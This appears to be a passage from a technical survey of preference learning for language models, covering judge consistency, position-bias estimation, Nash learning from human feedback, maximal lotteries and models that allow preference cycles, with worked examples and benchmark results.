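Training a model specifically to judge usually makes it more consistent. On SAGE's hard set, five of the six specialised judges that Feng and colleagues tested gave 21% to 35% fewer conflicting verdicts than the models they were built from. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, gave 10% more. The most consistent of the six, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, still gave conflicting verdicts on 44% of pairs, compared with 39% for the general-purpose Qwen3-4B.

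Specialised judges often learn from a stronger model's verdicts, and may learn its inconsistencies too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, filter these verdicts before training. In their experiment, the teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers from 14 models in both orders, with conflicts recorded as ties. The filter has three steps:

1. Find each group of answers in which every answer beats or ties with every other, either directly or through a chain.
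2. Rank the answers within each group by how many answers they beat or tie with overall, and treat equal counts as ties.
3. Keep only the verdicts that agree with the new ranking, which were about 80% of the total.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then learned from either the full or the filtered data. The table's middle column gives the share of answers in a group that no ranking can satisfy. This can be far higher than the share of cyclic triples, because a single chain can include many answers.

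| Judge | Answers in an inconsistent group | Agreement with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Student, all data | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Student, filtered data | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Removing a random 20% of the data had almost no effect on consistency, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. The filtered student gained mostly consistency rather than accuracy, since agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions. It was also much more consistent than its teacher but agreed slightly less with people.

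The improvement may come from reducing position bias in the training data rather than from removing cycles. When the teacher picks the first-listed answer in both orders, its two verdicts contradict each other, and the filter keeps at most one of them, so the student sees fewer examples of position bias. Training a third student on data with only the contradictory pairs removed would show whether removing cycles adds anything.

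Wang and colleagues tested whether more consistent scoring also produces better training data for chatbots. They trained two models by direct preference optimization, choosing the preferred answers with either whole-number scores out of five or probability-weighted scores on a 100-point scale. The finer scores raised win rates on AlpacaEval from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 805 questions.

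### Estimating the order effect and adding human labels

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate position bias as part of the ranking model. For each judge,

log-odds that A beats B = r_A - r_B + b if A comes first, or r_A - r_B - b if B comes first

where b is that judge's position bias. This avoids a distortion that arises from averaging probabilities. Suppose b is 2. Averaged over both orders, an answer wins 61% of comparisons with a score lead of 1 and 74% with a lead of 2. If the averages followed Bradley-Terry, doubling the lead would raise 61% only to 71%. The averages still rise with the lead, so they preserve the order of the answers, but they misstate the gaps.

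DIAL doesn't need both orders for every pair. If A comes first against B, B against C, and C against A, the score differences cancel and the three log-odds add up to 3b, where b is the position bias. This saves calls, but only works if the judge has a single ordering. A judge with no position bias that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each would also produce a positive total. Fitting the model would then give a strong position bias and three equal scores. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this mistake.

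If a developer compares a new model only with older ones and always shows the new model's output first, they can't tell how much of its win rate comes from its quality and how much comes from being shown first.

DIAL's second stage uses human comparisons to adjust a consensus of the model judges' scores. In the *anchored* version, the human labels determine a single number that multiplies all the consensus scores. Ranking 20 models from human labels alone would require estimating 19 score differences, so the anchored version needs far fewer labels. But the human labels can't change the judges' ranking unless that number is negative, which reverses the whole order.

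The *adaptive* version lets human labels change the consensus itself. It sets the model judges' weight by estimating how well each possible weight would predict human votes left out of the fit.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 model judges and more than 410,000 verdicts on three sets of human preferences. When they showed 95% of pairs in only one order, a fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL remained stable. On Chatbot Arena data, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes even with few human labels. A fit to human labels alone needed 800 labels to give usable scores in every trial.

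With only 2,000 model verdicts, adding human labels hardly improved the anchored version, as expected, because those labels can't reorder the models. It did improve the adaptive version. A simpler method of combining human and model rankings performed almost as well as the adaptive version with 800 human labels, and slightly better with 3,200.

Of these remedies, DIAL guards most directly against a ranking that is consistent but wrong, because human votes can override the judges in its adaptive version. It still assumes that each judge has one score per model, so it can't represent a real cycle in a judge's preferences.

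## Can preferences be learned without assuming a single ordering?

A model can learn preferences without assuming a single ordering by predicting the win rate for each pair directly, which allows for cycles. A developer can then use those win rates to train a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. These methods often score higher on benchmarks than methods that use Bradley-Terry reward models, but there is little evidence that the gains come from representing cycles.

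### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π' of P(π beats π')

where π' is any competing policy. Each policy gives its own answer to the same prompt, and P is the chance that the answer from π wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither policy could do better by changing alone. A competitor can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. The equilibrium guarantees exactly that.

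Take the cycle from the earlier sections, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy gives each answer. At the equilibrium, a competitor that always gives the same answer wins exactly half the time:

always A: 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.4c = 0.5

always B: 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.7c = 0.5

always C: 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5c = 0.5

Since a + b + c = 1, the second equation reduces to a = c and the first to b = c/2. The policy therefore answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward without a penalty always answers A.

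The guarantee protects against losing more often than winning, but it doesn't maximise wins against a particular opponent. Against a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium policy wins exactly 50% of comparisons, while always answering A wins 53%. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, question whether preparing for the worst possible opponent is the right goal for a language model.

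Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward, because a policy that trains against itself can go round the cycle. If it mostly answers A, then C becomes the best reply, then B, then A again. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ blended probability × exp(η × win rate against the blend)

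where η is the step size. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large model. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that another algorithm converges quickly without a penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, as in the example.

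Munos and colleagues tested six versions of Nash-MD with different blends on summarisation, using a large language model as judge. The versions won between 28% and 60% of their comparisons with an RLHF model. The researchers say they did not set out to show that either approach was better, and picking the best of six versions would overstate Nash-MD's performance. Their results also contain a small cycle, though the margins are so narrow that they could easily be noise. The RLHF model beat a self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat an average of past policies in 51.2%, and that average beat the RLHF model in 51.0%.

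*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with a way to explore new answers, and reports gains over both RLHF and earlier Nash methods with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

### The voting rule behind Nash learning

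Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a penalty reproduces a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which Kreweras described in 1965 and Fishburn studied in the 1980s. The rule chooses a lottery over the options that wins or ties, on average, against any other lottery. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two answers pick each equally often, so those collecting the data must show the answers in random order.

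If one option wins a majority against each of the others, the rule always picks it. In the earlier colour example, the rule picks blue, whereas a reward model ranks red first. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B by self-play on the same preferences, the model almost always answered blue, whether or not green was an option. On the evenly balanced cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time.

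Maximal lotteries also keep near copies of one output from changing the results for the others. Adding a copy of C to the cyclic example moved the top Bradley-Terry score from A to B. Under maximal lotteries, A stays at 40% and B at 20%, and the two copies of C split the remaining 40%.

However, an answer's probability under this rule can fall when the answer improves. If A's win rate over B rose from 70% to 80%, the equilibrium probability of A would fall from 40% to 33%, and C's would rise to 50%. Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries lack monotonicity, the property that rules this out, while the Borda ranking has it.

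Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed policy reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a single answer. But the policy's probabilities need not match the share of people who favour each answer. Suppose the win rates in the example come from people who each have a consistent ranking. The share who rank an answer first can't exceed its lowest win rate, which is 40% for A and 30% for B and C. These limits add up to 100%, so 40% of people must rank A first, 30% B and 30% C. The equilibrium gives C twice as often as B.

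With only two answers, the equilibrium always gives the majority's choice, as an unpenalised RLHF policy does. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a method that estimates the possible first-choice shares from pairwise data and keeps the policy close to them.

### Giving each answer a vector

A preference model that reads two answers together has to run once per pair, or 28 times for eight answers, and its output can depend on their order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It processes each answer once, so the cost grows linearly with the number of answers, and represents it by a vector. With two coordinates,

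log-odds that A beats B = λ × (a1 × b2 - a2 × b1)

where (a1, a2) and (b1, b2) are the two vectors and λ depends on the prompt. The product is antisymmetric, so swapping A and B only changes its sign. The model therefore has no position bias of its own, though it can still learn one from its training labels. If every vector has the form (score, 1) and λ is 1, the formula reduces to the difference in scores, i.e. the Bradley-Terry model.

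In practice, the model gives every vector length 1, so in two dimensions only its angle matters. The log-odds that A beats B are then λ times the sine of the angle from A to B, so an answer is more likely than not to beat any answer less than 180° ahead of it. With A at 0°, B at 104°, C at 208° and λ at 0.87, this gives the cycle's win rates of 70%, 70% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough coordinates, the same kind of product can represent any set of win rates, whereas mixtures of Bradley-Terry models can represent only the weaker cycles.

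On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models were right 50% to 63% of the time. No ranking can satisfy more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so any reward model could get at most about 67% right.

On the ordinary RewardBench benchmark, the best version raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The results were less clear when Zhang and colleagues used the preference models to train a chatbot. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than with a Bradley-Terry reward model in all 12 comparisons, but after correcting for answer length it was lower in 10 of them. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley-Terry.

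### Separating the ordering from the cycles

With two coordinates, the General Preference Model can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. The members' vectors are spread around the whole circle, and no answer can have all of them within the next half turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this and show that adding coordinates doesn't solve the problem for every cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score for each answer:

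log-odds that A beats B = (r_A - r_B) + cyclic part

If the cyclic part must average zero for each answer, the split is unique. Each answer's score is then its average log-odds against all the answers, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. In the example, the scores are about 0.15 for A, 0 for B and -0.15 for C.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
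| A over B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.41 | -0.29 | 0.70 |

Most of the preference structure here is cyclic. A trained model separates the cyclic part from the ordering less cleanly. Huang and colleagues examined one whose vectors averaged (0.13, -0.51) instead of zero, and they acknowledge that its cyclic part may therefore have captured some of the ordering.

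The next table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the model usually picks the best of four answers. For the last two methods, it shows the score of the better of two versions.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid model | 57.63% | 70.95% |

Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid model to train chatbots by self-play, with a schedule that emphasises the scores first and gradually adds the cyclic part. This gave Gemma-2-9B a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval, against 48.8% for ordinary self-play with a Bradley-Terry model.

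### Moving from answer to answer

Koriyama and Liang turn preferences into a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Given a current answer x, the chain picks the next answer y with

probability of y ∝ starting model's probability of y × exp(strength of preference for y over x)

and repeats. In the example, with log-odds as the strength of preference and an even starting split, a chain at A moves to C 51% of the time, stays at A 34% and moves to B 15%. After one step, the overall probabilities are about 38% for A, 33% for B and 29% for C, which is also what RLHF gives with a penalty of β = 1. The chain eventually settles at about 38%, 32% and 31%.

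The example illustrates Koriyama and Liang's main theoretical result. When preferences are close to a single ordering, the first step nearly matches RLHF with each answer's average preference as its reward. The second step makes most of the correction for cycles. Nash learning with a penalty gives nearly the same result, at about 39%, 31% and 30% in the example.

The chain could also refine an answer while someone is using the model. Koriyama and Liang imagine three people whose rankings together form a cycle. A user who draws answers at random needs three on average to get their favourite, but only two if each new answer is the one most of the three people prefer to the previous one. A system that never repeated an answer would also need two on average, so the example doesn't show much benefit from following preferences. They test the theory in a small 20-item simulation and leave a practical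 implementation to future work, so there is no benchmark gain over Bradley-Terry to report.

### Would a flexible model learn the noise?

If most cycles in comparisons of AI answers come from noise, ties or position bias, a model that can represent cycles may learn errors that a Bradley-Terry fit would average out. Purely random errors are not a serious problem, though. Flipping 10% of all verdicts at random changes neither the equilibrium in the example, which stays at 40%, 20% and 40%, nor the Borda ranking.

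Sampling error on a close pair is more serious. If C beat A 50.1% of the time, the equilibrium would be almost evenly split between A and C. At 49.9%, A would beat both other answers and the policy would always choose it. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus". Their method maximises the policy's worst-case result over all sets of win rates within a chosen distance of the estimates. In a small controlled test, its worst-case result was better than Nash-MD's on every prompt, and outside model judges preferred its summaries in five of six set-ups.

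Koriyama and Liang prove that a penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the effect of small errors in the estimated preferences, which then change either the Markov chain's policy or the Nash policy by at most a fixed multiple of the error.

Neither approach can distinguish a real cycle from a bias that affects many labels in the same way. A sensible first step is therefore to check whether a model that allows cycles predicts new verdicts better than Bradley-Terry does. On Arena's votes, such models predicted slightly worse or barely better.

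### Do the gains come from representing cycles?

RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test whether a model ranks better answers above worse ones. A reward model with the right scores could answer every question correctly, so the ability to represent cycles gives no direct advantage. It could help indirectly if cycles in the training data distort a Bradley-Terry model's scores, but other differences between the models could also explain the gains.

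Added capacity, in the narrow sense of more parameters, is an unlikely explanation, because the extra coordinates add few parameters to a model with billions. Adding more coordinates also doesn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model scored 80.3% with two coordinates, 82.3% with six and 81.0% with eight. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model did slightly worse with four cyclic coordinates than with two.

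But the General Preference Model also differs from Bradley-Terry in ways unrelated to cycles. It fixes the length of the vectors, which limits how extreme its predictions can be, and adjusts their scale for each prompt. In four versions of their model, Huang and colleagues separately removed the prompt-specific scaling, the fixed length and a limit on the ordinary scores. The 12 resulting changes in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58, and three were gains. The hybrid model's lead over Bradley-Terry is 1.70 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama, so design details could account for much of it.

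Huang and colleagues also point to the hybrid model's better results on questions with several equally good answers. The published percentages are consistent with 102 such questions. If so, the hybrid model beat Bradley-Terry by two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

Their training schedule provides further evidence against cycles as the main cause. In the published setting, the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42 in the first three rounds, while the ordinary scores have weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58. With Gemma as the preference model, this schedule raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.75 points compared with giving both parts full weight throughout. The extra weight on the scores may itself have helped, but a method that relied on cycles would be unlikely to improve when training gave them little weight.

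*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published gain. It modifies GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model, GRPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval. The modified version, with a General Preference Model of the same size, reached 56.5% and produced shorter answers.

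They attribute the gain to the model's several dimensions. Their method puts the dimensions on the same scale before combining them, which makes it harder for a policy to score well by improving a single quality such as length. It also monitors training and reduces the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate. Both features could help even if nobody's preferences were cyclic. In each dimension, the method averages an answer's results against the rest of its group, so the answers in a perfectly balanced cycle would all get the same average.

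The training method matters. In the same table, two older methods reached 39.0% and 39.5% with General Preference Models of that size, lower than with Bradley-Terry. A more direct test would keep the training method, scaling and number of outputs the same, but combine the outputs into one score per answer. If the gain remained, representing cycles couldn't be the cause.

### Randomised answers and use in practice

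Users may not want a policy that chooses between conflicting answers at random, because someone who asked the same question twice could get opposite advice. In the example, one answer in five would be B, even though judges prefer A to B 70% of the time. However, chatbots already vary their answers, and without a penalty Nash learning needs to randomise only when every answer loses to at least one other by majority. If cycles are as rare as most tests suggest, Nash learning would differ from RLHF more often by picking the majority's choice where a reward model picks a compromise, as with blue and red.

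The benchmark results above come from research models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots. These results don't show whether any deployed system uses one of these methods, and companies often keep the details of their training private.
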